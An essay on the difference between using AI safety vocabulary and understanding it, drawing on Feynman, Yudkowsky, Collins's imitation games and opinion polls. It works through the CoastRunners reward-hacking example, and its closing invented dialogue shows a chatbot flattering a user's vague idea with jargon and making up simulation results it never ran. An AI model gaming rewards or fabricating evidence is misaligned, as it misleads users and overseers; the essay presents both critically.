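# Using AI safety terms without understanding them, and how to tell whether a claim has substance

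## What it means to use a term without understanding it

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than people. A central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Much of the current discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to continue text and use to build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have developed a technical vocabulary that many people outside the field now use too, often with a chatbot's help. Some of them know exactly what they are saying, but others can put the terms into sentences that sound right without being able to say what follows from those sentences.

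Buzzword-level engagement means using a field's terms in sentences where they fit without being able to work out what follows from them, apply them to new cases or notice when they are misused. Substantive understanding means being able to explain how something works, predict what changes when a condition changes, and say what would show a claim to be false. Both definitions depend on what a person can do rather than how they sound, which can mislead in either direction. A schoolteacher who has watched a class learn to pass a test without learning the subject understands much of what AI researchers call reward hacking, even if they have never heard the phrase.

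Understanding a term is also a matter of degree, and the same researcher may understand one idea deeply and know another only as a buzzword. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans complained about "lite" versions of theoretical terms in their own discipline, which seem to resolve a deep problem because people treat using the term as enough. They worried that one of their own terms was starting to be used this way.

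### The boat race

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train an AI system without doing what the designers meant that measure to capture. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example. OpenAI was training an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent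 more than human players.

This story and the term for it are easy to learn, but there is more to understand, as a simplified version of the game shows. This version uses invented numbers and adds a reward for finishing, which the real game's scoring lacked. Circling for targets earns 120 points a minute. The race takes three minutes, which is also the time limit, and earns nothing along the way. Finishing earns 200 points and ends the game. An agent that circles the whole time collects 360 points and an agent that races collects 200, so a well-trained agent circles.

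The designers now raise the reward for finishing to 400. Circling still earns only 360, so the agent finishes the race. Someone watching might say that the agent had been reward hacking because the reward was misspecified, and that the designers fixed the problem by aligning the reward with the intended goal. That explanation uses each term correctly. Then the designers double the time limit to six minutes and change nothing else. What does the agent do?

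| Finishing reward | Time limit | Race at once | Circle throughout | Circle, then race | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 minutes | 200 | 360 | no time | circle throughout |
| 400 | 3 minutes | 400 | 360 | no time | race at once |
| 400 | 6 minutes | 400 | 720 | 760 | circle for 3 minutes, then race |
| 200 | 6 minutes | 200 | 720 | 560 | circle throughout |

The agent circles for three minutes and then finishes, for 760 points. Someone who knows only the term has no reason to expect this, because they think the problem has gone away. Someone who understands the mechanism can predict it. To race, the agent must give up three minutes of circling, worth 360 points, so finishing is worthwhile whenever the reward is more than 360. This comparison determines whether the agent finishes, but not when it starts racing. Under the three-minute limit, the agent had to start immediately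 or not at all, so the higher reward seemed to fix the problem. When the agent has more time than it needs to finish, it can circle during the extra time without losing any points.

So no finishing reward, however large, will make the agent race immediately under the longer limit. If finishing earns a million points, circling before finishing earns a million and 360. The designers could fix this by rewarding each target only once, or by deducting more than 120 points for every minute that passes. DeepMind (2020) described the boat's target points as a reward given along the way to make learning easier, and noted that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, that means the agent gains points for moving to a better position and loses the same number for moving back, so a full circle earns zero points overall.

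The prediction assumes that training finds the highest-scoring strategy, though real training sometimes settles on a worse one. If a thoroughly trained agent raced straight to the finish under the six-minute limit, the explanation above would be wrong or incomplete. Someone who says only that the designers aligned the reward has made no prediction about the six-minute game, so its result couldn't show them to be wrong.

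### Knowing the name and knowing the thing

People were complaining that words can stand in for knowledge long before the present interest in AI. In *What is Science?* (1969), a talk given to science teachers in 1966, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a boy who scoffed at him for not knowing that a bird was a brown-throated thrush. Feynman's father had already taught him that a person could learn the bird's name in several languages and still know nothing about the bird, only what people call it. His father preferred to ask why the bird kept pecking at its feathers, and to go and watch whether it pecked more just after landing.

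Later in the talk, Feynman described a first-grade science book with pictures of a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike, and the question of what makes each one move. The answer in the teacher's edition was "energy makes it move". Feynman replied that one could equally well say energy makes it stop. If a child answers that the spring unwinds and pushes the gears, another child can dispute that and check by opening the toy, but there is no such way to settle a doubt about "energy makes it move". Feynman's test was to ask the pupil to say what the lesson had taught without using the new word.

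Feynman had seen the same thing in much more advanced students. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), he described teaching future physics teachers in Brazil, in a building that overlooked a bay. He gave them strips of polaroid, which passes only light polarised in one direction, and asked how they could find the absolute direction of polarisation with a single strip. They had no idea, and said nothing when he told them to look at the light reflected from the water. Yet when he asked about Brewster's angle, they immediately recited that light reflected at this angle from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised, gave the direction of polarisation, and added that the tangent of the angle equals the index. They did not connect "a medium with an index" with the water in the bay.

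Another student Feynman met in Brazil could do more than recite. In an oral exam, the student calculated how far a sheet of material displaces a beam of light that passes through it at an angle. Feynman afterwards asked what would happen to the image of something on a table if one looked at it through a tilted block of glass. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle of the glass, as it would with a mirror. He did not see that the calculation he had just done applied. These stories are poor evidence about Brazilian education, since they come from one visitor who told them long afterwards to entertain. But they give reason to doubt that using the right words, or even doing the right calculation, is the same as understanding.

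Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, sharpened the complaint in two 2007 essays. *Fake Explanations* opens with a story from a collection of science jokes. A physics instructor shows a class a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The students feel that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. When he asks why, they suggest air currents or strange metals as the cause. The real reason is that he turned the plate around before they came in.

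In Yudkowsky's example, a student guesses that the near side of a plate is cooler "because of heat conduction". Heat conduction is real, but it would ordinarily make the near side warmer. A student who uses it to explain a cooler near side would have used it whatever happened. Used that way, the explanation makes both outcomes equally likely, so touching the plate can't change anyone's confidence in it. As Yudkowsky writes, "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." A physicist who applied heat conduction would measure the plate at a few points and conclude that someone had turned it around a couple of minutes before.

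The companion essay, *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), explains how people come to talk like this. A pupil who says "heat conduction" may get some credit because the teacher has been using that phrase lately, while one who says "I don't know" gets none. The phrase works as a password, and school trains people to treat the password as knowledge. Yudkowsky recalls being proud, at nine, of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. Years later, he spent three days on the wave equation before he saw why it was true, and realised that until then he'd had no idea what a physicist meant by "wave".

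To pass Feynman's test, a person must explain the idea in other words. Yudkowsky's test is harder to pass without understanding, because the person must say what they expect to happen. A fluent speaker can paraphrase "reward hacking" as "gaming the metric" and still not know what the boat in the CoastRunners example would do in six minutes.

### Borrowing a meaning from experts

People constantly use words they could not explain and leave the meaning to others. Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) gives a good reason to think nothing is wrong with that. Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm", he was still talking about elms, because other members of his community could tell the trees apart and his use of the word relied on theirs. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

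Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagined a patient who knows many ordinary facts about arthritis and tells a doctor that it has spread to his thigh. When the doctor explains that arthritis is a disease of the joints, the patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his leg. Burge argued that the patient had held a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief about some private ailment he called "arthritis".

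If Putnam and Burge are right, a newcomer who says that a chatbot is reward hacking has made a claim about reward hacking, and it may well be true. Yudkowsky denied something close to this. He thought it a bad habit to suppose that the student who answers "Waves!" has made a true statement just because the physicist who says it has. He probably went too far on that narrow point, but his question about what the student can expect or do as a result still stands. The student's sentence is true thanks to the physicists, but it doesn't change what the student expects of light.

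Borrowing a term's meaning from experts also has conditions. Putnam thought that a speaker needs some minimum grasp of the term, and that there is little point in discussing tigers with someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is one. The speaker should also accept correction, as Burge's patient does from the doctor, and much of that case's plausibility depends on his doing so. Finally, there must be experts who have settled what the word covers. They have only partly done so for "reward hacking" and are still working on its definition. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), the researcher Cassidy Laidlaw began with the same boat race and remarked that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it, then proposed a definition meant to improve on that.

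A person who borrows a term's meaning from experts can repeat a claim that uses the term and ask questions about it. But the borrowed meaning doesn't equip them to extend the claim to a case the experts haven't discussed, which is what they do when they announce a new idea about alignment.

### Fluency without practice

Other people can talk extremely well about a field they have never worked in, and they can extend a claim. From the mid-1990s Harry Collins spent about a decade among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he went to nearly all their conferences. He recalled in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus, but could discuss the physics with them fairly well. He called this interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists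 about a field without being able to practise it.

An argument that Collins and Evans reprinted gives an idea of the standard. In 2000 Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins took up the case of a disaffected LIGO scientist and maintained that the team did not yet know enough about noise in such instruments. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level, and that the hundredfold greater length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins interrupted the transcript here to challenge readers to work out what he said next. He had asked whether the prototype was running in the "power-recycled" configuration, which the large detectors would need in order to have enough light. It was not, and Barish granted that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought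 dealing with it would be tedious engineering rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a condition on which the reassuring result depended, much as someone does who asks about the time limit in the boat race. He told his readers that if they could not anticipate his question, or think of one as good, they had less interactional expertise than he did, even if his clear exposition had left them feeling that they knew as much. (Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.)

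To test for this kind of expertise, Collins, Evans and their colleagues adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A judge writes questions, typically six to eight, for two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who pretends to, and then says which is the pretender. In the best-known experiment, according to the researchers' own account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with ordinary colour vision. When the team ran the game with blind and sighted people, the blind participants passed as sighted more successfully than the sighted participants passed as blind. The proposed explanation is that blind people spend their lives hearing sighted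 people talk, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. Overall, *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) found that judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who lacked that socialisation.

Collins, who is not a physicist, took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered them. Nine other specialists read the two sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

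He tried again in 2015 with eight new questions, after several years of looser contact with the field. This time markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who had written it, giving a total out of 32. When four specialists marked the answers, the gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. When two social scientists without that background marked the same answers, the four scores were 19, 20, 17 and 19, leaving almost no gap between people who knew the subject and people who did not. If that small result holds more widely, a reader from outside a field can learn very little from how expert a text sounds.

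The games have limits. The organisers banned mathematical questions and, as Collins and Evans acknowledged, edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. Arsal and colleagues pointed out that some participants in the blindness experiment played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. *Spot the physicist*, a critical review in Physics World of Collins and Evans's book on expertise, objected that mathematics is central even to experimental work on gravitational waves, and that a physicist from another specialty would referee a paper in the field better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 scores somewhat weaken the second objection, since the neighbouring physicists did hardly better than the social scientists. But the reviewer may still be right about refereeing, because finding the error in a manuscript is a different task from answering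 eight verbal questions.

Interactional expertise is therefore compatible with substantive understanding, and often amounts to it. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins argued that managers of large technical projects and peer reviewers rely on it to make sound judgements about work they could not do themselves. But interactional experts lack practical skill. They cannot run the experiment that would settle a dispute, and they depend on continued conversation with people who can. Their knowledge can also go out of date. In 2015 Collins was sure that the physicists were wrong about why a detector should go underground, then discovered that the accepted explanation had changed in the previous ten years without his noticing.

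Reading alone doesn't give a person this expertise either. Collins distinguished it from primary source knowledge, which outsiders acquire by persevering with the journals. His usual example is a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joe Weber claimed to have found a correlation between gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts. To an outsider, the result looked like it could win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked people in the field what they made of the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. Similarly, someone who has read a hundred posts on alignment may know a great deal and still not know which ones the specialists ignore.

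### Bluffing and learning

In "On Bullshit", a 1986 essay republished as a short book in 2005, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another kind of speaker, the bullshitter, who does not care whether what they say is true. A bullshitter chooses words for their effect, usually on what listeners think of the speaker. Frankfurt argued that a liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it.

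Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, comes from an attitude, indifference to the truth, whereas buzzword-level engagement is the lack of an ability, and either can occur without the other. An engineer who understands reward hacking can still bullshit about it to investors, and a person with no technical background can care a great deal whether an idea about alignment is true but be unable to tell. Calling that person a bullshitter would be unjust, and a single written sentence is rarely enough to justify the charge. How a speaker responds to correction is better evidence. Burge's patient drops the claim about his thigh and asks another question, while a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no reason to drop a claim and can move on to another impressive phrase.

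Frankfurt thought that people can hardly avoid bullshit when they have to talk about subjects they do not know, and he partly blamed the belief that a citizen should have an opinion on everything. Public interest in AI now puts many sincere people under similar pressure.

Learners also use words before they understand them, and it is hard to see how else anyone could learn a technical language. Although Feynman scorned mere names, he told the teachers that people need words to talk to each other and that pupils have to learn definitions. He objected to making a definition the first lesson and calling it science. In *The Value of Learning Names* (2010), a reply to *Fake Explanations*, Jeff Kaufman argued that human knowledge is so large that people need an index to it, and that names are the entries. His chemistry class learned the ideal gas equation well enough to make predictions with it,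 and then heard that "van der Waals corrections" would make it more accurate for heavier molecules and unusual conditions. Hearing the name didn't improve his predictions, but he learned from it that a better model existed and when he might want to look it up.

A newcomer who can say "that sounds like reward hacking" has an entry of this kind and has noticed a likeness between two situations, but still has to work out what the term means and predicts. *Guessing the Teacher's Password* describes how a student could start with "heat conduction?", ask what the phrase means, arrive at the diffusion equation, ask what it predicts for the metal plate, see that it predicts the opposite of what everyone has just felt, and reach for a thermometer. Yudkowsky doubted that students would get far with this if they believed the phrase was already the answer. He also asked what happens when there is no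 teacher to say that the guess was wrong. The student in front of the plate finds out within a minute, but someone who picks up alignment vocabulary without a teacher can go a long time without finding out.

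## How well the public and AI researchers know the vocabulary

Finding out whether someone understands a term takes an interview and a problem like the six-minute boat race. Pollsters survey thousands of people, so they usually ask whether people have heard of something or think they could explain it. Only a few surveys include questions with a right answer. The results differ so much that people can cite them to call the public either well informed or ignorant.

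Nearly everyone in rich countries has heard of AI, but a person can hear about chatbots every day without encountering the word "alignment". According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 48 percent of US adults said in February 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022, and another 48 percent had heard a little. Pew wrote that 96 percent say they "know at least a little about AI", but it had asked what people had heard, not what they knew. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI, chatbots were the most common answer at 29 percent, compared with 8 percent for robots and science fiction and 6 percent for generative AI or LLMs.

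Even the amount people have heard is hard to measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about 1,240 people in March and again in July how much they had heard about AI. That amount can't fall over time, yet the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some people will have caught up on the news in between, but the same people's answers about how often they had used AI in the past month, which can rise and fall, were steadier, at 0.66.

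### Claimed knowledge and tested knowledge

*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 97 percent of UK respondents had heard of the term "Artificial Intelligence". Of all respondents, 17 percent said they could explain it in detail, 63 percent said they could partially explain it, and another 17 percent had heard of it but could not explain it. Ipsos did not ask for an explanation, so the 17 percent described in the key findings as people who "could explain what it is in detail" had only said they could. The government published the figures in January 2026, nearly two years after the interviews.

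How much people say they know about AI depends heavily on the answers they can choose from. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 45 percent of US adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 US adults, reported by DC Journal, only 8 percent called themselves "very knowledgeable". People also claim less knowledge when the question is narrower. In *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a survey by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), seven in ten people said they knew little or nothing about how AI systems learn from training.

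YouGov (2026) asked Americans what "LLM" stands for, and 34 percent answered correctly. Among people who used AI daily the figure was 41 percent, but that group had only about 180 members, so chance could account for most of the difference. Nearly half of all respondents said they were not sure, which suggests that most people who don't know the answer will admit it when a pollster tests their knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. Someone who can expand the abbreviation has only learned a name, in Feynman's sense, and may know nothing about how such a model works.

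A survey by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research came closer to testing that. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, reanalysed the data and found that 86 percent of US adults knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39 percent knew that the systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. The survey also offered four accounts of how a chatbot answers a question. The intended one, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28 percent, close to the 25 percent that blind guessing would produce. People weren't guessing blindly, though, since 45 percent chose the same wrong answer, that the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Some of them may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, but most of them probably misunderstood how chatbots work. Regular users did no better,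 with 27 percent right.

People sometimes understand a problem without knowing the term for it. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a chatbot making things up. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 percent of US adults had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, and 40 percent said they knew what people meant by it. But 74 percent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53 percent had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. It is easy to agree with a sensible statement, so the survey's false statements are a better test. Two thirds rejected the claim that AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and only half rejected the claim that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. So the public understands hallucination only partly, but better than it knows the term.

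The wording and dates of the main surveys were as follows.

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | How much they had heard or read about AI | 48% a lot, 48% a little |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 US adults | How much they had heard, read or seen about AI | 43% a great deal or a lot |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026, US adults | "How much do you feel you know about AI" | 14% a great deal, 31% a good amount |
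| Fenton and colleagues | February–March 2024, 1,189 UK adults | "Have you ever heard of the term Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" | 17% had, and said they could explain it in detail |
| YouGov | April 2026, 1,000 Americans | "What does LLM stand for? Please answer without looking it up." | 34% right, 48% not sure |
| Punya Mishra's blog | August 2025, 2,301 US adults | What a chatbot is doing when it answers, with four options | 28% right |
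| Eom and colleagues | October 2025, 2,519 US adults | "I know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating" | 40% agreed |

### Why self-reports mislead

Pollsters have known for decades that people will give opinions on things that do not exist. In "Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs" (1980), George Bishop and three colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on it, fewer than one in ten gave one. Many in the first group were probably doing their best to answer a question that assumed they knew what it was about.

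People also claim to know invented terms. In "When Knowledge Knows No Bounds" (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of 15 personal finance terms. They had made up three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. In a later experiment, an easy geography quiz made some participants feel more expert, and those participants claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist. In a 2014 essay, Dunning wrote that roughly 90 percent of people in a related study claimed some knowledge of at least one of nine fictitious concepts.

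People who felt more expert still tended to claim more false knowledge after being warned that some of the terms were fake, so a wish to impress the researchers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People seem to infer that they must know a term because they know the subject. This is a problem for surveys about AI, because someone who follows the news closely and feels well informed may be especially likely to "recognise" a term like scalable oversight from its sound.

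Studies that compare what people say they know about AI with how they do on a test have found only weak correlations. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three such comparisons, covering 2,765 people, and got a correlation of 0.055, which means self-ratings accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in test scores. One of the tests, the 51-question test in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge and at only 0.04 with self-ratings, so the two tests measure at least something in common. However, all three comparisons came from one research programme, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. Verí also drew on Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who compared four kinds of self-rating with three kinds of test score among 288 teachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. They found higher but still weak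 correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24.

A weak correlation means that a person's confidence is a poor guide to where they would rank on a test. It doesn't show that everyone overclaims, and modest people may know more than they say. The two surveys on hallucination are slight evidence of this. In August 2025, 51 percent picked the right meaning from a list, but two months later only 40 percent of a different sample said they knew what the word meant.

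### AI researchers

Some machine-learning specialists don't know the vocabulary well either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. They rated their familiarity with a list of concepts on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The first two columns of figures below show how many chose each end of the scale, and the rest said they knew a little.

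| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
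| Coherent extrapolated volition | having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract states that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37 percent must have heard of it. Pew made the opposite mistake by treating having heard of something as knowing it.

These are self-reports, so actual knowledge may be lower. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, a specialist who doesn't know a term may still know the idea. In the same survey, 43 percent had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for adjusting a model to minimize its average error on the training data, which many of them do in their work. 51 percent agreed that drives for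 self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven accepted something like the idea without being familiar with its name.

Respondents who knew more of the safety vocabulary tended to take the risks more seriously. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that misbehave, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggested that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

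That is possible, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and firmly rejected the idea that one can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Only about 26 people in the survey knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so those ten could account for much of the difference. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of his suggestion, but the result doesn't support the hope that sceptics will change their minds once someone explains the terms. A sceptic can also know what instrumental convergence means and still think the argument for it is bad.

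### When official usage changes a word

The meaning of a term can shift while people are still learning it. In September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order didn't change the legal definition of AI, so even a simple program that sorts benefit claims can be called "Super Intelligence" if it meets that definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, a meaning the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in a 2014 book.

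Suppose an agency announces that it has adopted Super Intelligence to process claims. Readers who know only the researchers' sense of the term will wrongly conclude that the government has a machine smarter than any official, while those who know only the agency's sense may think a proposal to ban superintelligence would ban all AI. Deferring to experts, as Putnam described, now settles what the word means only if the reader knows which group the speaker is deferring to.

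The meaning of "alignment" has loosened too. The "AI Alignment" section of *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling company Civiqs, reports that 44 percent of Americans think AI is a bad thing and 35 percent a good one. Civiqs treats these answers as showing whether AI is aligned with what people want. That is a reasonable question, and some researchers do use "alignment" broadly. But a system could be very unpopular even though it does exactly what its designers intend, and people could like a badly misaligned chatbot because it flatters them. Elsewhere, the report describes machines escaping human control as the worst outcome of a failure of "AI alignment", which is much closer to the technical sense.

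Pollsters asking about advanced AI can avoid some of this confusion by defining their terms. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave 2,000 US adults a short description of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking about them. In the resulting report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent wanted companies either to wait for proof that people can control superhuman AI safely before building it, or never to build it at all. Because respondents had just read a description, the result doesn't measure how many knew the idea beforehand, and different wording might have produced a different figure.

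### Whether thin knowledge makes an opinion worthless

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

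These figures imply that about 2 percent of voters both expected AI to end humanity and put it in their top two issues. That is about one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. Both rates are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction apparently made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

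Many of these voters may have formed an opinion on the spot, as people did about the Public Affairs Act. Answers in people's own words fit this reading. Civiqs asked in what ways AI was unsafe and sorted 4,565 replies by each person's main concern. Only 8 percent were chiefly about AI becoming autonomous or a Terminator scenario. The most common concern was misinformation and mistakes, at 21 percent. But a person can expect extinction and mention something else first, so the 8 percent figure does not contradict the voters' answers.

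Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs believed the voters were sincere. They argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it affect their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers a similar psychological explanation, that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with themselves. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

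The voters may also be more consistent than the headline suggests. Someone who expects extinction in three centuries, or who thinks no government can prevent it, has good reason to vote on the cost of living. People can also care about AI without ranking it among their top two issues. A poll could help decide between these readings by first asking whether people had thought about the question, as Bishop's interviewers did, and then asking when they expected extinction and what they thought anyone could do about it. If most of the 27 percent said they hadn't thought about it, the figure would be weak evidence of what the public believes.

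People who know few details can still hold reasonable views if they rely on the right cues. Samuel Popkin argued in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) that voters use shortcuts such as party labels and the opinions of people they trust, because studying every issue would take far more effort than one vote is worth. Arthur Lupia tested the idea on a hard case, California's 1988 ballot, which had five competing measures on insurance reform. In "Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias" (1994), he reported a survey of 339 voters in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like those who knew the details.

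On this view, a voter who supports outside testing of AI models doesn't need to be able to define instrumental convergence. It may be enough to know that the companies have a commercial interest in passing the test and that independent specialists think the testing is worthwhile. Similarly, the three quarters of Americans who know that a confident AI answer can be wrong know enough to check a chatbot's advice about a medicine, even if they don't know the word "hallucination".

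How much this helps depends on the guides. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that people can learn from a speaker whom they believe to be knowledgeable and to share their interests, or who would be penalized for lying. Voters have trouble applying these conditions to AI risk. Field cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. AI companies' interests are also harder to judge than those of Californian insurers. When an AI company warns that its product could be dangerous, a listener can take the warning as an admission against the company's interest or as an advertisement for the product's power.

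Shortcuts also do less well on average than the Californian case suggests. In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had been fully informed. An individual's actual probability of choosing a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. Cues can even lead people to give opinions on things that don't exist. When the Washington Post reused the fictitious Public Affairs Act in a 1995 poll, more people offered a view if the question said that President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it.

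Someone with a new theory of alignment usually has no expert guidance on whether it is right, because nobody they trust has looked at it yet. Knowing whom to believe about AI in general won't tell them either. A voter choosing between policies can at least look for people who have studied those policies.

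## How a chatbot turns a vague idea into expert-sounding text

People with a new theory of alignment and no expert to ask often turn to a chatbot. Suppose a parent has noticed that children learn right from wrong mostly by living with people who care about them, and types, "AI should learn ethics the way a family teaches a child." The idea is vague but has some merit. Families correct a child for years, largely by example, and most children learn to handle situations that nobody warned them about. A researcher might ask whether an AI system trained on corrected examples copes with new situations better than one trained on written rules. In the invented conversation below, neither the user nor the chatbot asks this question. A real chatbot might object or ask what the user means at any point.

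### An invented conversation

When the parent asks what it thinks of the idea, the chatbot replies that current methods impose values through "external reward signals", whereas the parent's proposal lets values emerge through "relational, developmentally scaffolded value learning". The reply adds nothing about families that the parent hadn't already said, but it makes the idea sound like part of a research field.

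The parent is encouraged and asks for more detail. The chatbot names the idea Familial Value Transmission, or FVT, and divides it into three layers. The Attachment Layer "establishes relational trust", the Modelling Layer "internalises ethical exemplars" and the Autonomy Layer "enables value-consistent generalisation". A programmer who wanted to build the Attachment Layer wouldn't know whether to collect data, add a stage of training or write a paragraph of instructions.

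The parent worries that this isn't scientific enough and asks for the mathematics. The chatbot offers an equation:

A(t) = αB(t) + βM(t) − γD(t)

In the equation, A is alignment at time t, B is "bonding coherence", M is "moral resonance", D is "value drift", and the Greek letters are weights. To use it, someone would need a way to measure B, M and D and a reason to choose particular weights. Without these, the equation fits any outcome. If a system with strong bonding behaves badly, someone can say that the drift was high or its weight was large. Because the equation adds B and M, it also implies that enough bonding can make up for having no moral resonance at all. Multiplying them would imply that it can't. The parent never chose between these claims and may not know that the equation implies one of them.

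Then the parent asks whether the framework works. The chatbot answers that "in simulated evaluations across 500 ethical dilemmas, FVT reduced value drift by 37 percent compared with standard training". Nobody ran any simulations, and this chatbot had no way to run one. Twenty messages later, when the parent asks about military AI, the chatbot recommends starting with the Attachment Layer, "given FVT's demonstrated effect on drift".

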